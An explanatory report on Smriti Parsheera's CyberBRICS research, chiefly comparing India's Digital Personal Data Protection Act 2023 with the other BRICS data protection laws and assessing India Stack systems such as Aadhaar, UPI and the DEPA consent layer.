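# Smriti Parsheera's CyberBRICS research on data protection, digital infrastructure and AI policy in India and the other BRICS countries

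## The CyberBRICS project and Parsheera's part in it

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who writes about privacy, data governance and the Indian state's digital systems for identity, payments and records. Around the start of 2020 she became a fellow of CyberBRICS, a project at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro that compares the digital policies of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Her writing for the project runs from blog posts in 2020 to a 2025 book chapter on India's data protection law. Nearly all of it is about India, and most of the comparison between countries comes from the project's editors.

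### BRICS and the origins of the project

In 2001 Jim O'Neill, an economist at Goldman Sachs, coined "BRICs" for Brazil, Russia, India and China, four large economies that he expected to grow quickly. He did not have a political group in mind, but the four governments later formed one. They met informally on the margins of the UN General Assembly in 2006, held a first summit in Russia in 2009 and brought in South Africa in 2011 (Belli, 2025, *Understanding the BRICS countries, their digital cooperation*). Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024 and 2025, bringing the membership to eleven. CyberBRICS has kept its full country studies to the original five, and Parsheera compares India with the other four.

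BRICS has no headquarters and cannot bind its members, so there is no BRICS data protection law. Where the five countries' laws resemble one another, it is probably because they have borrowed provisions (often from Europe) and face similar pressures at home. Belli traces much of the group's interest in digital policy to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the agency's surveillance programmes. The targets included the personal phone of Brazil's president. The words "digital" and "cyber" do not appear in the leaders' first joint statement, from 2009, but appear 27 times in their 2024 declaration.

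Luca Belli, a professor of internet governance at FGV who had earlier worked for the Council of Europe, directs CyberBRICS. The project counts a December 2017 workshop at the UN Internet Governance Forum in Geneva as its inception meeting, which makes 2018 its first year of work. Officials from the Brazilian foreign ministry and the Russian telecommunications ministry attended the workshop. The project set out to map existing rules, identify good practices and suggest policies. Its *About Us* page now lists three research areas: cybersecurity and personal data; connectivity and digital transformation; and artificial intelligence governance and industrial policy.

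Artificial intelligence seems to be a later addition to the project's research areas. FGV Rio Law still describes the project by an older set of areas, the third of which is the digitisation of government, and a CyberBRICS call for papers from 2020 used much the same set. When Parsheera joined, the project was about data, security and access, and AI became a separate research area afterwards.

The partner institutions are the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Jindal Global Law School and the Centre for Internet and Society in India, Fudan University and Hong Kong University in China, and Nelson Mandela University and Research ICT Africa in South Africa, but FGV's list has the University of Cape Town for South Africa and leaves out Jindal.

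### Three terms

The term "digital sovereignty" recurs throughout the project's publications but has no agreed definition. In *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, Belli (2024) takes it to mean agency, power and control over digital infrastructure, data and services. For a country, this means being able to control and regulate the digital technology it depends on. A government can pursue it by regulating foreign companies, requiring them to keep data on local servers, or building its own systems.

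India has built a good deal of digital public infrastructure. The term refers to shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which public bodies and private firms build services. The Indian government promotes its own collection of these systems under the brand "India Stack".

Aadhaar, the oldest part of that collection, is a digital identity system that links a unique number to a resident's fingerprints and other biometric and demographic data. The government launched it by executive order in 2009, and Parliament passed a law for it only in 2016. Parsheera (2025) writes in *Awaiting the dawn of data protection regulation in India* that it covers more than 1.4 billion people.

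### Parsheera before and during the fellowship

Parsheera studied at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and earned a master's degree in law at the University of Pennsylvania. She worked on mergers at a Delhi law firm, then for the Competition Commission of India, the United Nations Development Programme and a government commission on financial legislation. According to *Smriti Parsheera*, a profile by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, by 2018 she was leading the work on telecom and technology policy at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights organisation, says she had helped set up that work.

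Parsheera's posts on The Leap Journal, an Indian policy blog, already covered the themes of her CyberBRICS writing. The blog's *Author* page (2017), which is still updated, lists posts on the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, surveillance reform, data localisation and whether "notice and consent" works. It also lists a 2017 post comparing financial reform in two BRICS countries, South Africa and India.

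She also took part in the debate she later described. She and her colleagues sent the government comments on successive drafts of the data protection law, and the 2025 chapter draws openly on those submissions. She wrote a book chapter on health privacy with B.N. Srikrishna, the retired judge whose committee produced the 2018 draft. As her involvement would suggest, she measures the final Act against the earlier bills.

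The dates of the fellowship have to be inferred from several sources. CyberBRICS advertised places for fellows with a deadline of 10 November 2019. Parsheera's first article on its site appeared in January 2020, and the project posted her fellow profile, *Smriti Parsheera*, within the next few months. In 2023, a speaker biography also titled *Smriti Parsheera*, from the Interledger Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open payment systems, still listed her as a fellow. By 2025 the foundation was calling her an independent researcher and listing CyberBRICS among her previous work.

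The CyberBRICS team page still lists her as a fellow, but it is probably out of date. It gives NIPFP as her employer, while other biographies from her time at CyberBRICS already describe that as a former post. The fellowship therefore lasted from about the beginning of 2020 until some point between late 2023 and 2025, and she is best described as a former fellow.

For much of this time she was also a doctoral student at the School of Public Policy of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, and was completing her PhD in 2025. Her more recent research, for the Interledger Foundation, is on digital and financial inclusion in Lahaul-Spiti, the remote Himalayan district she comes from.

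### What she wrote for CyberBRICS

The sequence below comes from CyberBRICS's *India* page and the project's other listings. Some of these texts appeared elsewhere before CyberBRICS posted or announced them.

- January 2020: In a post on the data protection bill then before Parliament, Parsheera asks who would keep the proposed regulator in check.
- Spring 2020: Two posts follow India's rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all content alike, from a 2016 regulation on tariffs to the problem of enforcement.
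- Mid-2020: With three co-authors she analyses Aarogya Setu, the health and contact-tracing app that the Indian government launched that April.
- Around the turn of 2021: In a magazine conversation, she and Sarayu Natarajan of the Aapti Institute discuss the difficulties of AI activism from an Indian perspective.
- Late 2021: Gaurav Jain and Parsheera audit the performance of facial processing tools on Indian faces.
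- 2022: A paper in the *African Journal of Information and Communication* examines how digital transformation differs from one Indian state to another.
- 2022: An article on large technology firms reviews India's policy responses to them and the rise of what she calls "alt big tech".
- January 2023: A book chapter examines the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, India's technical scheme for managing consent to data sharing.
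- April 2024: "Stack is the New Black", in *Computer Law & Security Review*, traces the evolution of India Stack and what she calls "stackification", the spread of its model from sector to sector.
- 2025: The chapter on India's data protection law appears in the project's Oxford University Press book.

CyberBRICS also lists *Private and Controversial*, the 2023 collection on public health and privacy in India that Parsheera edited.

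### How the project compares countries

For each CyberBRICS book, a specialist in each country writes a national study, and the editors write the chapters that draw the studies together. The project's first book, on cybersecurity regulation, appeared in 2021 and established this format. It has five national studies between an opening and a closing chapter by Belli. Each study covers data protection, consumer protection, cybercrime, public order and cyberdefence.

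For the Oxford book, *Personal data architectures in the BRICS countries* (2025), Belli and Gaspar kept the plan and gave the national authors a common outline. Each was to introduce the country's legal system and human rights record, describe the surrounding rules, analyse the data protection law and examine the bodies that enforce it. Parsheera's chapter follows this outline closely. Before discussing the new Act, she explains how an Indian bill becomes law, reports that the American organisation Freedom House rates the country "partly free", and describes the older patchwork of rules on personal data.

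A shared outline makes the countries easier to compare, and the editors compare them to promote what they call legal interoperability, meaning rules compatible enough for data and services to cross borders. In *Building bridges to foster sustainable data flows amongst the BRICS countries*, Gaspar and Belli (2025) accordingly look for a "shared data protection skeleton" and propose model contract clauses for data transfers. They record differences, including wide exceptions for government access to data, but their emphasis differs from Parsheera's. They place India and China among the most innovative of the five countries, and they read India's term "data fiduciary", its name for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, as stressing a duty of care. Parsheera reports the same intention behind the term but finds the duties attached to it narrower in some respects than those in other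 BRICS laws.

That chapter is the only text on the list in which she compares India directly with the other BRICS countries as a group. She does so mainly in the introduction and conclusion, with shorter remarks in between on matters such as data transfers and the regulator's powers. For law in the other four countries, she cites Brazil's statute, a Brazilian study of one legal ground for processing data, and a law firm's note on Chinese audit rules. She cites no separate source for Russia or South Africa, and otherwise relies on the companion chapters in the same book. Her comparisons are therefore an India specialist's account of how India differs from the others, rather than a five-country study.

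The other items on the list are about India, even when they address a question that arises everywhere, such as how to regulate large technology firms. One more comparison, not on the list, was a 2023 conference session for the Interledger Foundation on what others could learn from the payment interfaces of India and Brazil.

Parsheera had a smaller part in the editors' own comparative work. In *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries*, Belli and Doneda (2022) thank her and five other CyberBRICS researchers for "valuable support and feedback". Belli thanks her again in the opening chapter of the Oxford book, which is largely based on that article. Neither note specifies what she contributed. Presumably she provided information on Indian law, but the argument that the five countries' laws are converging is Belli and Doneda's.

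Parsheera did not write the India chapters in the project's other main volumes either. The contents list on the *CyberBRICS* page of Allameh Tabataba'i University (ATU) in Tehran credits the India chapter of the 2021 cybersecurity book to Anja Kovacs, who directs the Internet Democracy Project in India. Min Jiang and Belli edited the Cambridge University Press volume on digital sovereignty, which came out around the turn of 2025 and does not follow the plan of one study per country. Venkatesh Hariharan and Sarayu Natarajan wrote its chapter on India's national payments corporation, Vashishtha Doshi and Henrique Estides Delgado compared Brazil with India, and Johannes Thumfart discussed India alongside China and Russia.

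CyberBRICS lists no separate country report by Parsheera on cybersecurity or AI. Her work on AI for the project consists of the conversation on activism, the facial processing audit and a short part of the 2025 chapter on automated processing. A later fellow from India, Amrita Sengupta, has taken up AI directly. According to Global Network Initiative's *Amrita Sengupta* profile, her research at FGV covers AI governance, AI sovereignty and how AI interacts with digital public infrastructure.

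## India's data protection law compared with the other BRICS laws

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's first general law on personal data. Parsheera calls it a necessary start, but finds it weaker than India's earlier bills and, in several respects, than the laws of Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Her comparison with the earlier bills is detailed and well supported. The texts of the other four countries' laws support some of her comparisons with them, but the rest need qualification.

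### From the privacy judgment to the Act

An expert group recommended a privacy law in 2012, but no bill reached Parliament for years. In 2017, in a case that grew out of challenges to Aadhaar, nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right under the Constitution. Four of them added that the state must protect privacy as well as refrain from intruding on it. While the court was hearing the case, the government appointed the Srikrishna committee, which delivered its draft bill in July 2018.

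The government brought its own version to Parliament in December 2019. A joint committee of 30 members studied it for two years and proposed many changes. The government gave these changes as its reason for withdrawing the bill in August 2022. It issued a much shorter draft late that year and announced that it would not publish the comments it received. It introduced the final bill on 3 August 2023, the two houses passed it on 7 and 9 August, and it became law on 11 August. In Parsheera's view, this haste undid five years of consultation. She observes that Brazil took about as long as India to negotiate its law, but that its process was more coherent from one stage to the next.

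India was the last of the five BRICS countries to pass a data protection law. Russia's law dates from 2006, South Africa's from 2013, Brazil's from 2018 and China's from 2021. Like India, South Africa had a long wait between passing its law and applying it. The main provisions took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply.

### Rights, purposes and duties

The Act has 44 sections, compared with 98 in the 2019 bill. Parsheera concedes that length alone proves little, and Russia's law has only about 25 articles, but much of the text that India dropped protected individuals. She writes that India removed a separate limit on collecting data, a right to data portability (taking one's data to another provider) and a right to be forgotten, provisions that many other BRICS laws contain.

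In the case of portability, "many" refers to two laws, Brazil's (article 18) and China's (article 45). Russia's and South Africa's laws do not provide for it. The right to be forgotten is harder to compare because the phrase covers different things. In India's 2019 bill, it was a right to stop someone from continuing to disclose personal data, separate from the right to have data erased. The DPDP Act still includes a right to correction and erasure (section 12). Russia has let people ask search engines to remove certain links since 2016. Brazil's law allows deletion in some circumstances, but in 2021 the country's Supreme Court rejected a general right to suppress truthful, lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed. India's omission is therefore less unusual than the chapter suggests.

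Her objection about purposes is stronger. Under section 6(1), consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, and section 5 requires organisations to give notice when they ask for consent. But section 7 lists "legitimate uses" that need no consent, including state benefits, employment and volunteered data. Parsheera argues that the limits on purpose and the duty to give notice do not apply to these uses. In the other four countries, the general principle of purpose limitation applies whether or not the organisation relies on consent.

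The contrast is less sharp in two respects. The rules made under the Act require public bodies that process data to provide benefits to collect only what they need and to tell people how to exercise their rights, although the government can change those rules more easily than Parliament can change the Act. Section 7 also has no equivalent of "legitimate interests", an open-ended ground on which companies in Brazil can process data without consent, so Indian companies have less freedom in this respect.

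The Act also has no separate category for sensitive data such as health records, while the other four laws all set stricter conditions for such data. It weakens the duty to keep data accurate as well. The 2019 bill applied that duty generally, but section 8(3) of the Act applies it only when the data is likely to affect a decision about the person or when one data fiduciary passes it to another.

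The Act imposes duties on individuals, whom it calls "data principals". Section 15 forbids them to file frivolous complaints, suppress material information or give false details, and they can be fined up to 10,000 rupees for a breach. Parsheera accepts that people should act in good faith, but thinks the threat of a fine may deter them from using their rights.

### Security and data breaches

Before 2023, India's main data protection provision was section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which Parliament added in 2008. It required companies to pay compensation if their failure to maintain reasonable security for sensitive personal data caused someone a loss. India thus regulated data security before privacy in general, an approach that resembles China's, but Parsheera argues that the motives were different. In her account, the Chinese government has been concerned mainly with security,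 whereas India acted because its outsourcing companies were losing business from foreign clients who worried about weak data protection. She quotes an official who in 2004 hoped to introduce privacy norms "without increasing compliance costs for companies".

That origin helps to explain why section 43A covered so little. It left out government bodies and non-sensitive data, and the known cases mostly concerned bank fraud, access to financial information and falsely obtained SIM cards. The new law, the DPDP Act, also gives the outsourcing industry special treatment. Section 17(1)(d) exempts Indian firms from most obligations, though not the security duty, when they process the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client.

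The DPDP Act extends the security duty to all digital personal data and sets its largest penalty, up to 2.5 billion rupees (somewhat under US$30 million), for failing to meet that duty. This is well above the maximum fines in Brazil (50 million reais per violation) and South Africa (10 million rand). China can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its annual turnover.

Section 8(6) of India's law requires an organisation to report a breach to both the regulator and every affected person. Parsheera considers this an improvement on the 2019 bill, which would have let the regulator decide whether individuals should be told. She does not compare the rule with those in the other BRICS laws, but it is stricter than most of them. South Africa's rule is the closest to India's. Brazil requires notice only where the incident may cause significant risk or harm, China lets a company skip individual notices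 if it has effectively averted the harm, and Russia requires a report to the regulator but not to the people affected.

India's new law repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which gave people a right to compensation, and does not replace that right. Fines under the new law go to the government. The other four BRICS laws all let people who are harmed claim damages.

### Exemptions for the state and the right to information

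Section 17(2)(a) allows the central government to exempt any state agency it names from the entire Act. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. Indian agencies can already intercept communications without a judge's approval, so Parsheera argues that a data protection law should have curbed their powers. She finds the Act worse than the 2019 bill because it omits the bill's provision for procedures, safeguards and oversight, and because it also exempts the central government's processing of any data an exempted agency passes to it, for any purpose.

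Parsheera and her co-authors proposed a narrower exemption in their comments on the 2019 bill. An exempt agency would still have needed a clear and lawful purpose, limits on collecting and keeping data, and adequate security. It would also have had to appoint someone such as a retired judge to approve its processing of personal data. Manish Tewari, a member of the joint committee, wanted a tribunal to approve each exemption. Parsheera doubts that the telecom tribunal that now hears appeals under the Act is the ideal body to do this, but would prefer it to the government deciding alone.

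The chapter contains little about how the other BRICS laws treat security agencies. South Africa's law comes closest to Parsheera's proposal, because it excludes national security and criminal investigation only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards (section 6). Brazil's law excludes similar activities but calls for a separate law with proportionate measures. China's law formally covers state bodies but excuses them from notifying people when notice would impede their work.

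The wording of these laws is a poor guide to how they work in practice. Belli warns in the book's opening chapter that some BRICS governments' unrestricted access to personal data may undermine data protection altogether. He also sees benefits for development when a state can steer how data is used, but Parsheera gives these benefits much less weight.

She objects on transparency grounds to the DPDP Act's change to the Right to Information Act, 2005, which lets citizens obtain records from public authorities. Section 8(1)(j) used to exempt personal information from disclosure if it had no relation to public activity or if releasing it would invade privacy without good reason, unless a larger public interest justified disclosure. Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act replaced this with an exemption for any "information which relates to personal information". Parsheera calls this a blanket exemption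 and writes that the balancing provision is gone.

That goes slightly too far. The government points out that section 8(2) of the 2005 Act still lets an authority release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm. But officials can now refuse by default whenever a record concerns an identifiable person, even if it is about that person's public duties.

### A Board without rule-making power

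The 2019 bill proposed an authority that would write regulations and enforce the law. The Act creates a Data Protection Board, which investigates violations and imposes penalties but cannot make regulations. The government decides how long companies may keep data, which large companies face extra duties and which countries companies may not send data to. It has no statutory duty to consult the public first. Parsheera contrasts the Board with the authorities in the other BRICS countries, which can make regulations.

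The contrast is accurate but has little bearing on independence, her other concern. Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can make rules because they are arms of the state, so they are not models of independence from government. Brazil's authority has broad regulatory powers. South Africa's Information Regulator can regulate fewer subjects, but its statute makes it independent and answerable to the National Assembly. India's Board has less power and less independence than South Africa's regulator. Under the rules, committees led by senior civil servants recommend its members.

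### Sending data abroad

The Srikrishna committee's 2018 draft would have required companies to store a copy of most personal data in India, and the 2019 bill limited data localisation to sensitive and "critical" data. Section 16 of the Act drops the requirement and lets companies send data to any country the government has not blacklisted. Parsheera calls this more liberal than the approach of any other BRICS country, and she is right about the default rule. Even in South Africa, which has no general localisation rule and seldom requires advance approval, the sender needs a legal ground such as consent, a contract or adequate protection at the destination.

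The default of allowing data transfers abroad has large exceptions, as Parsheera explains. Section 16(2) preserves stricter rules for particular sectors, and India already has many, covering payments, telecommunications, government data in the cloud and company accounts. The draft rules of January 2025 proposed two more powers. The government could set conditions on making data available to foreign states and their agencies. It could also order "significant" data fiduciaries, which it designates based on the volume or sensitivity of their data or the risks they pose, to keep specified data in India. A company that can move data freely today could therefore face a localisation order later without any change to the Act.

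The table gives the main rule in each country's general data protection law.

| Country | Scope | Regulator | Transfers abroad | State exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Digital data only | Board decides cases; government makes rules | Free unless government restricts the country | Government can exempt named agencies from the whole Act |
| Brazil | Data in any form | National authority with broad regulatory powers | Adequate country, approved contract terms, specific consent or another listed ground | Security, defence and criminal investigation fall outside, subject to a separate law |
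| Russia | Digital data and organised paper records | Roskomnadzor, a government agency | Advance notice to regulator; local databases for citizens' data | State secrets fall outside; security and police work can limit access rights |
| China | Data in any form | Cyberspace Administration, alongside ministries | Official assessment, certification or standard contract, with exemptions for many smaller transfers | State bodies fall inside, with exceptions to notice |
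| South Africa | Digital data and organised paper records | Independent Information Regulator | Adequate protection, consent, contract or another listed ground | Security and crime fall outside where other laws have adequate safeguards |

### The case for a shorter law

The government presented the bill's brevity as a strength. In 2023 it described the bill as "SARAL", the Hindi word for simple and an acronym for a simple, accessible, rational and actionable law. The text uses plain language, worked examples and few cross-references. On this view, a small business should be able to read and follow the law, and details that may need revision belong in rules.

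Companies objected mainly to the cost of complying with the 2019 bill. Parsheera reports that the US technology industry asked Indian agencies to set up a new working group on it, and she thinks such pressure probably shaped the final Act. That is plausible, since the Act drops the general localisation rules, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The argument from cost has some merit. Large companies can comply with complicated rules more easily than their smaller competitors, and Brazil also makes allowances for small firms. But the argument supports only simpler duties for business, not exempting security agencies or denying the Board the power to regulate. The Act is also short partly because it leaves more than twenty matters to be set out in separate rules.

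### The final rules and what is in force

The government issued the final rules in mid-November 2025, ten months after the draft that Parsheera discusses. They set the timetable that the draft had left blank. The provisions creating the Board took effect at once, registration of consent managers (intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent) began after a year, and most of the rest follows after eighteen months. The final text also gives organisations at most 90 days to answer a complaint. The powers to restrict transfers remain and are now in rules 13 and 15.

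The most consequential addition is rule 8(3), which makes organisations keep personal data, along with the related traffic data and logs, for at least a year, for purposes that include state security. The draft had required them to keep security logs for a year. The change strengthens Parsheera's complaint that the law expands the state's access to data when it should limit it. A 2026 order further clarified the rules on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

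In December 2026 most of the Act was not yet in force. Rijo (2026) reports in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that the wider duties and penalties begin on 13 May 2027. Until then, section 43A and its 2011 rules continue to apply. But the Act has narrowed the public's right to information since November 2025, eighteen months before individuals gain enforceable rights over their data.

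India's Data Protection Board exists in law but has no members. In May 2026 the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. By August, courts had begun referring litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026). The appointments were still not final as of 14 November, an official said in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Parsheera was therefore still correct that the other four countries have functioning systems and India does not.

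### The court challenges

Parsheera expected the courts to revisit the law, and the Supreme Court is now hearing two kinds of challenge. One group of petitions challenges the change to the Right to Information Act. At a hearing on 7 August 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi raised a point close to Parsheera's own objection when he asked whether Parliament could prohibit all disclosure of personal information or had to take a proportionate approach (Roy, *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*).

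The other challenge concerns the law's lack of an exemption for journalism, which her chapter does not discuss. In October, 21 publishers, including Network18 and NDTV, asked the court to strike down parts of the law, according to The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body’s petition*. Roy and Chatterjee's *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* reports that the publishers' lawyers argued that the lack of an exemption amounts to censorship in advance. Comparison with earlier drafts and the other BRICS laws helps the publishers, because India's 2019 bill had an exemption for journalism and the laws of Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa all make some allowance for it.

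On 27 October the court asked the government to respond to the publishers' request to suspend the disputed provisions (Hindustan Times, *Data protection law challenge*, 2026). It listed the case for 17 November together with the pending petitions (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*, 2026). By early December, no stay or final ruling had been reported.

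## India Stack and the case for legal safeguards before technology

India was running digital identity and payment systems for hundreds of millions of people years before it passed the DPDP Act, most of which is still not in force. Parsheera's work on India Stack examines the consequences of building the systems first. She considers them useful and does not want India to stop building them, but she objects to the government making people depend on them before it has settled who is accountable for them.

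### From a bank account to a loan

Suppose Meena, a shopkeeper, wants a bank account and, a year later, a loan. She could use all four layers of India Stack, which its designers call the presence-less, paperless, cashless and consent layers.

The bank first has to check who Meena is, which it can do without her visiting a branch. She gives it her Aadhaar number and a one-time code sent to her phone. The bank passes these to the agency that runs Aadhaar, which confirms the match and, with her permission, supplies her name and address.

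If the bank wants another document, she can share it from DigiLocker, an online wallet that gets driving licences, degree certificates and similar records directly from the bodies that issue them. She signs the application electronically. DigiLocker and the electronic signature service both rely on Aadhaar to confirm her identity.

Her customers can then pay her through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts immediately. A customer can use Google Pay with one bank to pay Meena, who uses Paytm with another, because all the banks and apps follow the same technical standard. These payments also create a digital record of her takings.

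When Meena applies for the loan, the lender asks to see that record. She opens the app of an account aggregator, the financial sector's version of a consent manager. The request states who wants which records, for what purpose and for how long. If she agrees, the app creates a digitally signed record of her consent. Her bank then encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them.

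Lenders can now judge a borrower by her income instead of asking for collateral, which IT for Change (2021) calls "flow-based credit". This is a real benefit for a shopkeeper with steady takings and no property. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, set out the consent layer for sharing financial records in 2020 as the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), and presented it as a replacement for notarised printouts and other slow, costly methods.

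### How an industry idea became a state brand

The four-layer design came from iSPIRT, a software industry think tank that was promoting it by March 2016. Several iSPIRT volunteers had worked on Aadhaar. Parsheera traces what happened to the idea next in *Stack is the New Black?*, written in early 2023 and published in revised form in 2024.

The collection grew well beyond the original layers. The government's indiastack.global website came to list vaccination booking, telemedicine, school lessons and public procurement. The government also took over the brand, and its official accounts rarely mention iSPIRT, which owns none of the products. In 2021, the government began offering the model abroad, starting with CoWin, its vaccination platform.

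Other ministries have copied the model, a process Parsheera calls "stackification". The agriculture ministry began an "AgriStack" with a database of farmers, and the urban affairs ministry planned a stack for city government. In each case the state builds data registries and a common platform, and private firms offer services on top of it through APIs, the standard interfaces that let one program request something from another.

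To explain the model's appeal, Parsheera borrows the term "socio-technical imaginaries" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it in a 2009 study of nuclear power. An imaginary is a shared picture of a good society that a country tries to create through technology. In India's version, digital systems free poor people from corruption and paperwork. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in 2020 that the Digital India programme had become "a way of life", and companies such as Reliance Jio and Google invoke the same vision. Its appeal helps to explain why ministries keep choosing stacks, but is not evidence that the stacks work.

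### The digital divide

Parsheera contrasts the official vision with several figures. By the end of June 2021, Aadhaar was mandatory for 312 central government schemes, including pensions, scholarships and food supplies. In mid-2022, India had 38 internet subscriptions per 100 people in rural areas and 103 in urban areas. India scored 0.8 out of 1 for government services but only 0.22 for people on the World Bank's 2016 Digital Adoption Index.

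The World Bank score is the weakest of these. Parsheera describes it as a measure of opportunities and welfare, but it is based on access to mobile phones and the internet at home. It also predates the cheap mobile data that Jio introduced in September 2016. The subscription figures are better evidence, although they count someone with two SIM cards twice, so the urban figure can exceed 100.

Internet access and digital payments have grown since. The telecom regulator counted just over a billion internet subscriptions in mid-2025, up from about 830 million three years earlier. Only about 42 per cent were rural, though nearly two-thirds of Indians live in rural areas. UPI handled 7.8 billion payments in December 2022 alone, a figure the preprint mistakenly gives as the total number of UPI payments. By August 2025, UPI was handling 20 billion a month.

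National totals also hide large differences between states. In *Understanding state-level variations in India's digital transformation*, Parsheera (2022) reports 186 internet subscriptions per 100 people in Delhi and 36 in the licence area covering Bihar and Jharkhand. Only 38 per cent of Indian households had at least one person who could operate a computer and use the internet. Kerala and Goa, which had run digital literacy programmes, did much better. State governments also control the land permissions that companies need for cables and towers, so a central programme can stall for reasons its designers cannot fix. She states that none of this is an argument against digitalisation.

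More recent research supports her account of the differences between states but is more optimistic about the trend. ICRIER's *State of India's Digital Economy* (2025) finds that many middle-ranking states are well placed to catch up with the leaders. Its scores, reported in TelecomLive's *'Digital progress uneven across states'*, still range from 63.6 for Delhi to 25.1 for Jharkhand. Arora and Sapre (2025) compare 18 states in *Rural-Urban Digital Divide* and conclude that poorer states and rural people need more attention.

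Unequal access does the most harm when there is no offline alternative. Early in the Covid vaccination campaign, people had to book through CoWin, which required a code sent to a mobile phone. The government said appointments would ration scarce doses and prevent crowding, but the Supreme Court criticised it for overlooking people who could not use the system.

### Compulsion and accountability

The preprint identifies four problems: the digital divide, limited public participation, data protection law that lags behind the technology, and weak accountability. The abstract of the published *Stack is the New Black?* lists three "fault lines", with coercive adoption first. It no longer lists the lag in data protection law, perhaps because India passed the DPDP Act between the two versions. The emphasis on coercion sharpens her criticism, because making a system compulsory is a government's own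 choice, unlike a digital divide it may have inherited.

One example is Aarogya Setu, the Covid contact-tracing app, which used Bluetooth and location data to record which phones had been close to each other. More than 127 million people had downloaded it by mid-July 2020. The Home Ministry at first required all employees to use the app. After protests, it asked employers only to make their "best effort" to have employees use it. Many delivery services still required their workers to have the app, and some states demanded it for travel permits.

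No statute specifically governed Aarogya Setu. In *Analysis of India's Aarogya Setu app*, Parsheera, Narendran and colleagues pointed out that a government committee set the app's data rules and could change them at any time. They proposed an ordinance, a temporary law that the President can issue when Parliament is not sitting, partly because officials might later use the app's data for a national system of health records.

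They were partly right. In 2022 the National Health Authority linked the app to India's new digital health IDs, but the government told Parliament the following year that it had ended contact tracing and deleted the data. Even without a statute, public pressure had also led the government to publish the Android app's code and name the private contributors within about two months of the launch. But users had no legal way to enforce any of these commitments.

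Aadhaar shows why legal safeguards should come before technology. About a billion people had enrolled by the time Parliament passed the 2016 law, so it was too late for Parliament or the Supreme Court to decide whether India should build the system. The government passed the law as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 2018 but restricted its use by private companies. A 2019 amendment let banks and telecom firms continue to use it with customers' consent.

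Eight of the twelve India Stack products in Parsheera's table have no statute or specific legal framework. One of the eight is office software for civil servants, which has little need for its own Act. The lack of a legal framework matters much more for contact tracing, vaccination records and telemedicine, which handle health data.

Parsheera's evidence of poor participation is mostly procedural. Under a 2014 policy, ministries should publish draft laws and summarise the comments they receive, but they can skip this when they consider it impractical. Many digital projects also begin as "blueprints" or "strategies", which never go before Parliament.

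### What logged consent leaves unsolved

DEPA, the consent layer, is the part of India Stack that most resembles a legal safeguard. Parsheera assesses it in a chapter of *Emerging Trends in Data Governance* (Punia, Mohan et al., 2022). She starts with the failure of ordinary online consent. The average Indian smartphone user has about 70 apps, and reading their privacy policies at half an hour each would take 35 hours.

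Logged consent is clearly better than that. Meena can see what the lender wants and why, she can withdraw her agreement, and the log shows exactly what she agreed to. But once the lender has her records, nothing technical stops it from using them for something else. The Reserve Bank of India forbids this, but Meena is unlikely to find out if it happens. In October 2021, a month after the system went live, guidelines against misuse were still being finalised, according to the website of Sahamati, the non-profit body that sets standards for account aggregators.

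Meena also cannot negotiate. The lender decides what to ask for, and if she refuses, she may not get the loan. Parsheera also expects requests to multiply as more sectors join, until people approve them as mechanically as they now accept privacy policies. Jain (2025) argues instead that consent managers reduce this consent fatigue. Both could be right, since a single app makes it easier to review old permissions but does not reduce the number of new decisions. Figures on how often people refuse requests or withdraw consent would help settle this.

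Parsheera's most original objection is that having less data in circulation can also empower people. DEPA encourages hospitals, banks and government departments to digitise and share more records, and any company that wants data from the system must also supply it. That exposes people to more profiling and more breaches. However, she does not fully address the drawback that without a digital record, Meena would probably need collateral again.

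She also warned that state backing for one design would discourage others, such as a trusted adviser who looks at people's data and recommends what to share. The law has since moved in the direction she feared. AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) traces the Act's consent managers to DEPA, and the rules require them to pass on data without being able to read it, so they could not act as the kind of adviser she describes. The Data Protection Board, which is responsible for registering consent managers, still has no members.

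The position has improved on one point since Parsheera wrote the chapter. The Reserve Bank's rules did not then provide for a body like Sahamati, but in March 2025 the bank published a framework for recognising a self-regulatory organisation for account aggregators.

### "Alt big tech"

In *India's Policy Responses to Big Tech* (2022), Parsheera applies the term "alt big tech" to UPI, DEPA and the Open Network for Digital Commerce, a government-promoted network that connects buyers and sellers across different shopping platforms. She defines the term more fully in a 2024 article for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, where it covers these infrastructures' state-backed monopoly, advantage in collecting data, gatekeeping role and control over technical standards.

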